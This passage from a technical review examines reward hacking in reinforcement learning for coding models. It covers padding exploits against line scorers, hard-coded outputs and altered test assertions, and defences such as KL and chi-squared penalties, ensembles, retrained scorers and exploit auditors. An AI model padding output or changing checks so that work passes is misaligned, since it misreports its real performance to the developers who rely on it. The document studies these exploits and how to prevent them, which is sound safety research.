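The measured results were nevertheless good. The main ablation tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on three security benchmarks. One requires code to be both secure and functional, while the other two measure only security.

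| Training | CWEval | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| With reinforcement learning, no token rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| With reinforcement learning and token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Reinforcement learning without token rewards made the model slightly worse on all three, and adding token rewards raised its results above where they started. The CWEval percentages are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, so the 7.7-point gain would be four tasks. General coding ability did not suffer. The score on HumanEval Pro, which tests whether a model can reuse its own functions, rose from 65.9% to 69.5%.

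These benchmarks would not detect padding, because a program with three redundant checks can be as secure and functional as one with a single check. Quan and colleagues therefore show that an additive token reward can improve security within one training run, but they don't rule out that the policy exploited it. Dividing a fixed bonus per program among the marked tokens would still direct credit to the safeguards, and longer safeguards would no longer earn more than shorter ones.

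## Evidence on KL penalties

Most of the remedies described so far change the reward for a line. A KL penalty keeps that reward the same but penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, so in principle it could also limit exploits that nobody foresaw. Its effectiveness depends on its weight β and on how improbable the exploit is under the reference model.

### The policy that the penalty aims at

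For one problem, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes program y, π_ref(y) the same probability under the reference model, and R(y) the program's total reward, including any line scores. The policy with the highest average reward after the penalty is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) discusses this result, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. With that substitution, the training objective becomes

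β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

The formula implies that one extra point of reward multiplies a program's odds against another program by exp(1/β). That factor is 1.1 when β is 10, 2.7 when β is 1, and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. With a β of 0.1, a program that earns one point more than another ends up about 22 times as common, even if the reference model writes it a thousand times less often. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, so it learns little. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same trade-off by interpreting the reward as evidence, which is taken as almost absolute truth under a weak penalty and leads to only a modest update under a strong one.

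Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy raises a program's probability relative to the reference model by the same factor for each point of reward, whether the point comes from padding or from passing a test. The penalty therefore protects against an exploit only if the exploit is rare enough under the reference model to offset its extra reward. Padding with comments or unused assignments may not meet this condition, because neither is rare in ordinary code.

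GRPO can weaken the KL penalty further. It divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, but DeepSeekMath's version puts the penalty in the loss function, so the penalty is not divided. If every program in a group fails and the line rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05, the division makes the differences between rewards 20 times as large, and a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 0.005 would without the division.

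### The price of a padding line

The KL penalties in this part are illustrative calculations, not measurements. Suppose a padding line has eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model. A policy that always writes the line has raised each probability to nearly 1. This adds log(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats per token to the KL divergence (nats are the unit when the logarithm is natural), or about 5.5 nats for the line. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.55. If the scorer gives the line a reward of 1, the policy still gains 0.45.

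The table compares this KL penalty with the maximum reward that one highly rated line or step could add in several of the training runs.

| Reward rule | β | Price of the line | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Xu and colleagues, summed step scores | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Cheng and colleagues, summed step scores | 0.001 | 0.0055 | 1 |
| Dai and colleagues, failing program, summed | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.25 |
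| Dai and colleagues, failing program, mean of 16 lines | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.016 |

Padding increases the reward in the first three rows. Both mathematics runs with summed scores collapsed despite their KL penalties. Gao, Xu and colleagues used the same β of 0.1 in the runs that Clip and Delta stabilised, so the change in the reward rule explains the improvement. Cheng and colleagues also used one β throughout, and their runs lasted far longer with the minimum rule than with the sum.

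In the last row, the penalty exceeds the gain. Averaging alone would still leave a small incentive to pad, but even a weak penalty can remove it if the padding is as improbable as in this example. The penalty is much smaller for a comment that the reference model would probably have written anyway.

### Why repeated lines cost less

Training computes the KL penalty on text the policy has written, so the reference model's probabilities depend on any padding already in that text. Language models tend to continue a repetition, which lowers the penalty for further copies.

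In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this tendency in a model with 750 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in every copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities rose with further copies, then levelled off. This happened even with sentences of random words, though the effect was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with.

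Newer models have the same tendency. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that repeating a sentence ten times sharply raised its probability in every large language model tested. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that a reasoning model's next-token probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop and become increasingly concentrated as the loop continues. In one example in *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), the probabilities quickly approached their maximum once a sentence began to repeat.

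Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* that exact copies account for only a small part of the repetition in generated code. More often, a model repeats a structure with different contents, such as a long chain of "elif" branches that each test another condition. In their example, the token that opens each branch became more probable with every branch, and so did the branch's tokens on average. A detector that looks for repeated text would miss this kind of padding.

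Dong and colleagues also took 512 pieces of correct code, repeated the last pattern in each 5 to 10 times, and had CodeLlama-7B, an open coding model, continue the text. When the model always chose the most probable token, it never stopped before the limit of 1,024 tokens. When it sampled at random with a temperature of 0.8, it stopped in 52% of cases. The second result is more relevant because reinforcement learning also samples at random. Even with random sampling, nearly half the programs ran to the limit without any reward for doing so.

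If repetition raises each token's probability under the reference model from 0.5 to 0.99, the eight-token line adds 0.08 nats to the KL term instead of 5.5. At β = 0.1, the penalty for each repeat is 0.008. Ten copies, each rated 1, would add 10 points to a summed reward and incur a total penalty of about 0.6, nearly all of it from the first copy.

A larger β does not solve this. β would have to exceed 12 for the penalty on each later copy to outweigh its reward. A correct answer was worth 5 points in Gao, Xu and colleagues' runs, and with a β of 12 those points would multiply its odds by only 1.5, so the policy would hardly learn to solve problems.

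The padded answer from those runs is consistent with repetition incurring little KL penalty. One of its last steps was the single word "ready", which the scorer rated 0.12. At β = 0.1, that reward offsets a penalty of 1.2 nats, which is enough only if the reference model would have written the step at least about 30% of the time. That seems unlikely in an ordinary solution, but less so after a hundred other very short steps. The inference is loose because training does not reach the exact optimum and each step also allows further rewarded steps. The repetition studies did not measure the penalty during training against a scorer, so the actual reduction from repetition is unknown.

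### Penalties and early stopping

In the gold-reward experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy of the same size, using several KL penalty weights. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, whatever the penalty weight. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without improving the gold score.

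With a heavier KL penalty, the gold score levelled off earlier, much as if the researchers had stopped an unpenalised run at that point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that, in practice, explicit penalties change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

For code, early stopping has an advantage over a KL penalty. A developer has to choose β before the run, and a poor choice lets the policy settle short of the peak in true quality or go past it. With early stopping, the developer can save checkpoints, test each on unseen problems, and keep the one that passes most often. Cheng and colleagues did something similar by reporting the best of the checkpoints they saved every 50 updates. All of their scorer-only runs eventually hacked the reward but still produced useful models this way. Early stopping could not have helped the summed-reward runs, which collapsed at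 update 25, before the first save.

Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be especially sensitive to training settings. They also note that PPO already discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the starting model. This implicit penalty seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit one, for reasons they could not explain. Their experiment used one score per response, so the result may differ for line-level rewards.

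### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when a KL penalty can, in theory, protect the true reward. They wrote the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and the answer depends on how often that error is extreme in text from the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

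If the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains about 10 points on average at a KL divergence of 0.15. With outputs that score a million points, the policy needs to write only one in 100,000 attempts for the same gain, and the divergence drops to 0.0003. The policy still behaves like the reference model on nearly every attempt, so the true reward may not improve.

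Under an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, that gain of 10 points requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats however large t is. The penalty can then work, but besides light tails, the proof by Kwa and colleagues assumes that the error is independent of the true reward and that the true reward has no upper limit. Under those conditions, the best policy's average true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero.

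The weak assumption is that error is independent of quality. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail, but only responses of middling quality have any error. Selecting ever higher proxy scores then yields middling responses whose errors raise their scores. The error in line scores can depend on quality in a similar way. Under the mean rule, highly rated padding raises a bad program's score more than a good one's, because the bad program starts from a lower average.

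Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for ordinary text and found that the rewards were mostly light-tailed. For 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat, the rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that dependence between error and quality, not heavy tails, explains the over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

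Averaging line scores bounds the reward, which rules out the heavy-tailed failure. Summed scores are bounded only by the maximum program length. If the probability of another copy of a line approached 1 as copies accumulated, the number of copies, and with it the summed reward, would have a heavy tail up to the length limit. If that probability levels off below 1, as in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the tail is exponential but can fall very slowly. In either case, later copies add no more to the KL penalty than earlier ones, so if one copy adds more reward than penalty, later copies do too.

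### The chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtained a guarantee by replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the reference model's own outputs. For a model that writes one program per problem, their theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)).

It measures each gain over the reference model in standard deviations. The χ² divergence is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's programs, minus 1. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it grows much more slowly when the policy favours text that is improbable under the reference model.

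A policy that always writes the padding line, which the reference model writes once in 256 times, has a KL divergence of 5.5 but a χ² of 255, whose square root is 16. If ρ is 0.8, the proxy reward must rise by more than 9.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. Repeating the line weakens this penalty too. If the reference model gives each token in later copies a probability of 0.99, nine more copies raise the square root from 16 to only 23, while a summed reward for the padding grows tenfold.

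The theorem also gives a weight for the penalty: the standard deviation of the proxy reward times √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The lower the correlation, the stronger the penalty should be. In code, developers could estimate ρ by scoring programs from the reference model and running their tests. But if all the programs for a problem fail, the true reward does not vary and ρ is undefined. The guarantee therefore does not cover these problems, where the line scorer has the most influence.

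Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five settings. The table covers three of them and gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best weight for each penalty. Rewards for the two simulations are in thousands.

| Training | Language model | Blood glucose | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 16.37 | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 | −57.38 |
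| KL, on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| Chi-squared, on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −1.29 |
| KL, on states and actions | – | −48.9 | −1.25 |
| Chi-squared, on states and actions | – | −47.6 | −1.15 |

In the glucose simulation, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin each time, staying close to the reference policy in every action, until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual states as well as unusual actions counteracted this, and mattered much more than the choice between KL and chi-squared. The added penalty makes no difference for a model that writes its answer in a single turn, but it could matter for coding agents that work over many turns.

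The language-model experiment followed the gold-reward design. The chi-squared penalty's lead of 0.13 over KL may be chance, since it is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Both penalties beat no penalty by more than 7 points, a gap that chance does not explain. This is good evidence that a KL penalty can prevent serious harm from a learned reward when nobody stops the run in time. The main comparison includes no run stopped early, so it does not conflict with Gao and colleagues' result. With either penalty, the policy ended up only slightly better than the reference model.

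*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework. Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment used one reward per response, so it does not show how well a chi-squared penalty would work with summed line scores.

### Recipes without a penalty

Many recent training recipes omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential recipe for mathematical reasoning, drops it because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *UloRL* (2025) also drops it. *FIPO* (2026) uses DAPO as its main baseline, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default algorithm, with a right-or-wrong reward. In code generation, Li and colleagues omitted the penalty when they trained on test results.

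DAPO removes both the KL penalty and the learned reward model, the latter because policies tend to hack such models, and rewards only correct final answers. Its case for removing the penalty therefore does not apply to a recipe that adds a line scorer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) still includes the penalty in the standard objective for rewards learned from human preferences.

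ReCode's runs are the closest test in code, since they combined a learned score with test results and had no KL penalty. Gating alone stopped the policy from quickly inflating the learned score, so a developer can do without the penalty if the reward rule already limits what the scorer can add. In mathematics, PRIME also trains on learned dense rewards without a KL penalty, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Cheng and colleagues note that such methods rely heavily on verified answers. In their comparison, a PRIME model averaged 48.9% over five benchmarks, close to the 48.3% they got from verified answers alone.

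Adding summed line scores to a DAPO-style recipe would be unsafe even with a KL penalty restored at the usual weights, because padding incurs so little penalty. The scores first have to be averaged, gated or bounded. A small KL penalty may then be worth keeping to cancel the remaining incentive to pad.

Developers can track KL divergence during training without penalizing it, but an average over tokens can hide an important change. *FIPO* reports earlier work in which reinforcement learning left the output distribution unchanged at more than 98% of generation steps and altered it at a few critical tokens. The padding line's 5.5 nats average less than 0.03 per token over a 200-token program. Plotting the number of lines per program would reveal the padding sooner.

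The best recent case for the penalty itself comes from *APO* (2025), which trained models to reason about images and text. Without a penalty, the model learned faster and did better on the reasoning benchmark MathVista for most of the run, but its results later declined. With the penalty, its MathVista results kept rising, and it did better on general benchmarks throughout. *APO* attributes the decline to forgetting earlier knowledge rather than to reward hacking, so the result supports keeping a penalty even when the reward is sound.

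APO's method loosens the KL penalty on extremely difficult questions to give the model more room to explore. With a learned line scorer, this would weaken the constraint on problems where no program passes the tests and only the scorer ranks the attempts.

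## Evidence on reward ensembles and retrained scorers

A KL penalty discourages the policy from exploiting the scorer's mistakes but does not correct them. Developers can also try to reduce the mistakes by training several scorers and combining their ratings, which helps if the scorers overrate different lines. Alternatively, they can repeatedly retrain one scorer on the programs that the policy currently writes.

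### Three ways to combine ratings

A reward ensemble combines several scorers' ratings into one reward, commonly by taking the mean rating, the lowest rating, or the mean minus w times the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean, so the third rule lowers the reward when the scorers disagree.

The table applies the rules to invented ratings of one line by five scorers, with w set to 0.5.

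| Ratings of the line | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.8, one at −0.7 | 0.50 | −0.70 | 0.32 |
| Four at −0.7, one at 0.8 | −0.40 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| All five at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the first row, one scorer gives a low rating to a line that the others rate highly. The lowest-rating rule uses that rating as the reward, whether the scorer has detected a real bug or is wrong. The low rating reduces the mean by only 0.3. The variance is 0.36, so the third rule subtracts another 0.18, and w would have to be about 3.3 to bring the reward down to the lowest rating.

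In the second row, the policy has produced a line that one of the five scorers overrates. If all five had rated it −0.7, every rule would have given −0.7. The one high rating raises the reward by 0.3 under the mean, by 0.12 with the variance penalty, and not at all under the lowest rating. When all five scorers overrate the line, as in the third row, none of the rules corrects the error.

The lowest-rating rule compares several scorers on one line, unlike PURE's minimum, which compares the steps of one answer under one scorer.

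### Five models with different seeds

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested the three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used the gold-reward design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The five proxies in an ensemble were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In one version, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels because human raters disagree about that often.

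The ensembles finished about 30% above the average single proxy with clean labels and about 75% above it with noisy labels. These results used 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 candidates. Only the ensemble that averaged its proxies' scores over-optimised, and it did so only with noisy labels.

Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the lowest-rating and variance rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without a noticeable loss in performance. With a single proxy, stopping it took a weight of 0.2, which clearly lowered the policy's gold score.

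Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement within the ensemble. On noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean rule, but only by about 20% under the variance rule with a w of 0.1. The policy trained on the mean evidently drifted towards responses that some proxies overrated. An ensemble of four or five proxies gave most of the benefit.

Ensembles of line scorers probably work less well than these results suggest. The researchers reversed labels at random, but the errors in completable-prefix labels are systematic, so every scorer in the ensemble can learn the same errors.

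### Different pretraining runs

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion using human labels. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Each of the five had a different seed, which also changed the sample of text it learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, so that they could compare ensembles of five reward models from separate pretraining runs with ensembles of five from a single run.

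The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on responses that one of them had selected as best. Models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model tended to overrate those responses too, while models from other runs gave them much lower scores. Sharing a pretraining run seems to make reward models extrapolate alike, so fine-tuning with new seeds adds little diversity.

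Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately. In best-of-n selection with the largest reward models, averaging the ensemble's scores chose summaries that beat ordinary ones 90% of the time with separate pretraining and 87.3% with shared pretraining, compared with 85.3% for a single model. Under reinforcement learning, a larger judge model's scores eventually fell in many runs with single models or shared pretraining, but with separate pretraining they fell only when the reward models were the smallest size.

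How the ratings were combined mattered less than how diverse the models were. Taking the mean was usually the best method or close to it, and generally better than taking the lowest rating, although the lowest rating did slightly better with smaller models on the summaries.

Some errors survived because all the models shared them:

- Policies trained to be helpful put about half of their answers in list form, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
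- Policies trained to summarise doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the source.
- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

Ensembles helped least with factual accuracy, where every reward model gave higher scores to answers that said little. A two-line program stub exploits a line scorer in the same way, by containing little code. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that differences between the ensemble members' scores are useful in borderline cases, but far from their training data the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

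The amount of hacking detected also depended on the judge. The larger judge, which had learned from the same preference data as the reward models, found less hacking than a separate language model that had not seen those data. A second line scorer trained on the same labels as the first would similarly understate hacking of the first, so developers should rely on unseen tests instead.

### Cheaper ensembles and shared bias

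Five scorers take roughly five times the computation of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one reward model and got gold scores similar to those of three separate models. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged the weights of several reward models into one. A policy trained on an average of six models beat one trained on the best single model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking further but did not raise the peak.

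Weight averaging requires models that share their pretraining, so it can't combine separately pretrained models, which helped most in the previous experiment. In a simplified model, Ramé and colleagues showed that a feature learned in a fraction p of the runs has influence p when the ratings are averaged and p² when the weights are averaged. The influence of a quirk learned in one run out of five therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.04, but the influence of a bias learned in every run stays at 1. They acknowledge that if every model relies on length, the average will probably do so too.

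Averaging ratings from more reward models reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) considered n reward models drawn independently from one training procedure. They proved that the expected gap in true reward between optimising the models' mean and optimising the procedure's average model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose each scorer's rating of a comment has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and all scorers also overrate comments by 0.3. Averaging five scorers reduces the standard deviation to 0.22, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.05, but the average still overrates comments by 0.3.

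The theorem is little help in deciding how many models to train, because its bound contains a constant that can be very large when the KL penalty is weak. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the constant's worst-case value is about five billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run ensemble experiments.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles on code more directly, with modest results. It gave policies programming tasks with visible unit tests, which they could game by hard-coding the expected outputs or changing the assertions. Llama-3.1-8B gamed 3.8% of the tasks before reinforcement learning and 56.9% after PPO with a single reward model. An averaged ensemble lowered this to 40.6%, which undid less than a third of the increase. A KL penalty lowered it to 43.7% but also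 reduced the share of programs that passed unseen tests on the first attempt, from 37.1% to 34.8%. The ensemble's pass rate was 36.5%.

The reward models in this experiment rated whole responses, and the exploit was gaming tests rather than padding. Still, the result shows that an ensemble can leave most of an exploit in place on coding tasks with fairly recent models.

### Why line scorers would agree about padding

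Suppose a developer trains five line scorers on completable-prefix labels, starting each from a different pretrained model. A harmless comment after a completable prefix is labelled +1, so a scorer that has learned its task correctly will rate it highly, and all five probably will. Their ratings will then have almost no variance, and the lowest will be close to the mean, so none of the three rules will discourage padding with comments. If comments are labelled 0, as Dai and colleagues did, the scorers will still agree on high ratings for unused assignments, which also pad the code.

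Mixing two sources of labels may not help either. PRLCoder, for example, also labels a needless assignment as good. At least one member of the ensemble would have to measure something else, such as whether a line raises the chance of success. A code-analysis tool that detects unused definitions could flag such assignments with less computation.

Ensembles work better against exploits that inflate only one scorer's rating. In the stress tests, for example, policies exploited the Skywork and Qwen scorers in different ways. If the reward had been the lower of the two ratings, on a common scale, a policy would have had to find text that inflated both.

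However, the lowest-rating rule could penalise sound code on hard problems. A prefix that the policy completes one time in ten has a 12% chance of being labelled −1. With five independently sampled sets of labels, there is a 48% chance that at least one set labels it −1. A scorer learns from many examples and would not reproduce every such error, but taking the lowest of five ratings still biases the score downward.

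Line scorers trained towards labels of +1 and −1 share a scale, which gives them an advantage over ordinary reward models in an ensemble. When a reward model is trained on pairs of responses, adding a constant to all its ratings for a prompt doesn't change the training loss. Ratings from different models may therefore not be comparable, and the lowest of them may be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to the loss to fix the scale.

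None of the training runs in the earlier sections used an ensemble of line or step scorers, though other researchers may have tried one. The closest method in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) is Universal PRM, which uses an ensemble of prompts to produce training signals for a single scorer. How well an ensemble protects line rewards during training is therefore an open question.

### Retraining the scorer with PRIME

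A frozen scorer becomes less reliable as the policy's programs move away from the scorer's training data. Retraining the scorer during the run addresses this directly, but sampling continuations to label the lines of every new program would take a lot of compute.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid line labels altogether. Their method, PRIME, uses an implicit process reward model, an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The scorer is a language model, and its reward for a token is

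β · log(scorer's probability of the token / reference model's probability).

Here β is a scaling factor of 0.05, not the weight of a KL penalty. If the scorer gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.4, the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. Training adjusts the scorer so that the sum of a program's token rewards predicts whether the program passes. A total of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance and a total of 2.2 to a 90% chance. The scorer learns only from final results, but the total can be divided among lines because it is a sum over tokens.

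In each round, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems, and software checks them. For code, the result is the share of tests passed. The same results train both the scorer and the policy. The policy's advantage combines the token rewards with the outcome reward.

### Frozen and updated scorers

Cui and colleagues trained an initial scorer on 500,000 extra answers from other models, then compared a run that froze it with one that kept updating it. They measured how well each scorer distinguished correct answers from wrong ones as the policy changed. The frozen scorer's accuracy started high but fell steadily, while the updated scorer's accuracy rose. The policy trained with the updated scorer also did better on the outcome reward and on test problems.

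The best results came from a scorer that started as a copy of the initial policy, with no prior training as a scorer. At first it gave every token a reward of zero, and it learned only from the current policy's answers. Cui and colleagues suggest that starting this way reduced the mismatch between the scorer and the policy.

The coding results for PRIME are more modest than its overall claim, which is that training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score across seven mathematics and code benchmarks by 15.1 points.

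| Training | Steps | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Outcome reward only | 240 | 28.3% | 26.7% |
| PRIME | 240 | 31.1% | 27.5% |
| PRIME | 320 | 36.1% | 28.5% |
| PRIME | 592 | 33.3% | 28.6% |

After 240 steps, PRIME led by 2.8 points on LeetCode and 0.8 on LiveCodeBench. The LeetCode percentages are consistent with a set of 180 problems, so the lead there would be five problems. The later fall from 36.1% to 33.3% would also be five problems, too few to establish over-optimisation.

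PRIME took 680 seconds per step, 28% more than the 531 seconds for training on outcomes alone, although the paper's text gives 24%. It reached the same outcome reward in 40% of the steps, so it needed only about half the total time.

### What retraining on test results can correct

Updating the scorer on test results counters exploits that make programs fail. If the policy starts writing a kind of line that the scorer overrates, and programs containing it fail, the next updates lower the scorer's rating of that kind of line. The updates don't correct padding in a correct program in this way, because the program still passes. If passing programs happen to contain more comments than failing ones, the updates may even train the scorer to reward comments.

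PRIME's baseline can also make rewards depend on length. It subtracts the average token reward of the other answers to the same problem from each token's reward, much like the baseline behind PURE's single-step exploit. Suppose that average is −0.002 and the policy adds 100 padding tokens, each with a reward of zero. Without discounting, the return from the first token rises by 0.2, a fifth of the reward for passing every test. If the average is positive, padding lowers the return instead.

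PRIME filters out problems whose success rate is too high or too low, so the scorer does not guide the policy on the hardest ones. This avoids the danger of relying on the scorer alone, but it also means PRIME's results provide no evidence that an updated scorer can safely guide a policy on problems where every program fails.

The accuracy comparison also concerns whole answers, so it does not show that PRIME gives credit to the right lines. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which token-level implicit rewards fit their training data but often generalise poorly. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) calls for making implicit rewards more faithful as step-level feedback. Poor generalisation would make constant updating more important, because the scorer would be reliable only on output close to the current policy's.

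In Cui and colleagues' PRIME experiments, the policy did worse when the implicit scorer was used as a value model than when it supplied rewards. Dai and colleagues' Qwen policy, by contrast, gained more from a value model initialised from the scorer than from the scorer's rewards. The two studies used different scorers and algorithms, so their results do not settle whether a scorer should supply rewards or a baseline.

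### Training a detector of exploits

In Adversarial Reward Auditing, a two-stage method, Beigi and colleagues keep the reward model frozen and train a second model, the auditor, to detect when a policy is exploiting the reward model.

In the first stage, a policy called the hacker learns to write responses that get a high reward and escape detection by the auditor. The auditor is a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters that takes the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuine. Its genuine examples are good responses from the preference data. Its exploit examples are hacker responses that score higher than the preferred response but shift the activations in a different direction from the usual shift between bad and good responses. Training alternates between the auditor and the hacker, so the auditor continues to train on new exploits.

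In the second stage, a new policy trains on

R · Aᵞ,

where R is the reward model's score, A is the auditor's probability that the response is genuine, and γ sets the strength of the gate. For code, γ was 3. A response with a score of 0.9 and an A of 0.9 then keeps a reward of 0.66, while one with the same score and an A of 0.2 gets 0.007.

With this gate, Llama-3.1-8B gamed 18.4% of the coding tasks, compared with 40.6% for the ensemble, and passed the unseen tests 38.4% of the time, the highest rate in the comparison. When the reward model was instead retrained once on the hacker's responses, without an auditor, the policy gamed 32.3% of the tasks. The auditor therefore prevented some gaming that retraining alone did not, but the policy still gamed the tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

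On high-reward coding responses, the auditor misclassified 5% to 6% of both the genuine responses and the exploits. Beigi and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.84 for code, meaning that the auditor ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit 84% of the time. Error rates of 5% to 6% would imply an AUC of at least 0.89, so the two results must come from different sets of responses, and the auditor is less reliable on the set used for the AUC.

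Auditors trained on other exploits were little better than guessing at detecting code gaming. The AUC was 0.58 for one trained on flattery and 0.55 for one trained on excessive length, where guessing gives 0.5. A developer would probably need a hacker that attacks the line scorer itself. The full procedure took about 72 hours on eight GPUs for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Applying the gate to line scores would require changing their scale, because multiplying by a number near zero shrinks penalties as well as rewards. On a scale from −1 to +1, a line rated −0.8 with an A of 0.2 would get about −0.006, so the policy would benefit when its bad lines were flagged as exploits. Shifting the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale would fix this but would bring back the positive reward for every extra line, so the developer would also have to average the gated scores or limit their total.

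The auditor would also need examples of padding. When Beigi and colleagues identified exploits with task-specific checks instead of activations, gaming was 19.8%, almost as low as with the full method. Unit tests could serve as such checks for programs that fail, but they could not detect padding in programs that pass. Examples of that padding would have to come from code analysis or from people.

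Combining an auditor with PRIME would be difficult because the auditor is trained on the activations of one frozen reward model, and every PRIME update changes the reward model.

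## What developers of coding models report

Most of the training runs described so far used models with fewer than ten billion parameters and lasted a few hundred updates. Some groups that train larger models, or train for longer, publish reports on what happened closer to full scale, but most of these reports lack controlled comparisons. A team that drops a method may report only that it failed, without the reward curves and pass rates readers would need to check why.

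### DeepSeek's case against process reward models

DeepSeek rejected process reward models when training a 671-billion-parameter model to reason, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which also appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. For mathematics and coding tasks, it rewarded the model by fixed rules and used no learned scorer of steps or whole answers. Software checked the final answers in mathematics and ran programs against tests.

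DeepSeek objected to learned step scorers partly because general reasoning has no clear unit that counts as a step. It also argued that nobody could label steps well enough, because automatic labels may be poor and people cannot label at the necessary scale. It wrote that a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the scorer takes more compute and complicates the whole process.

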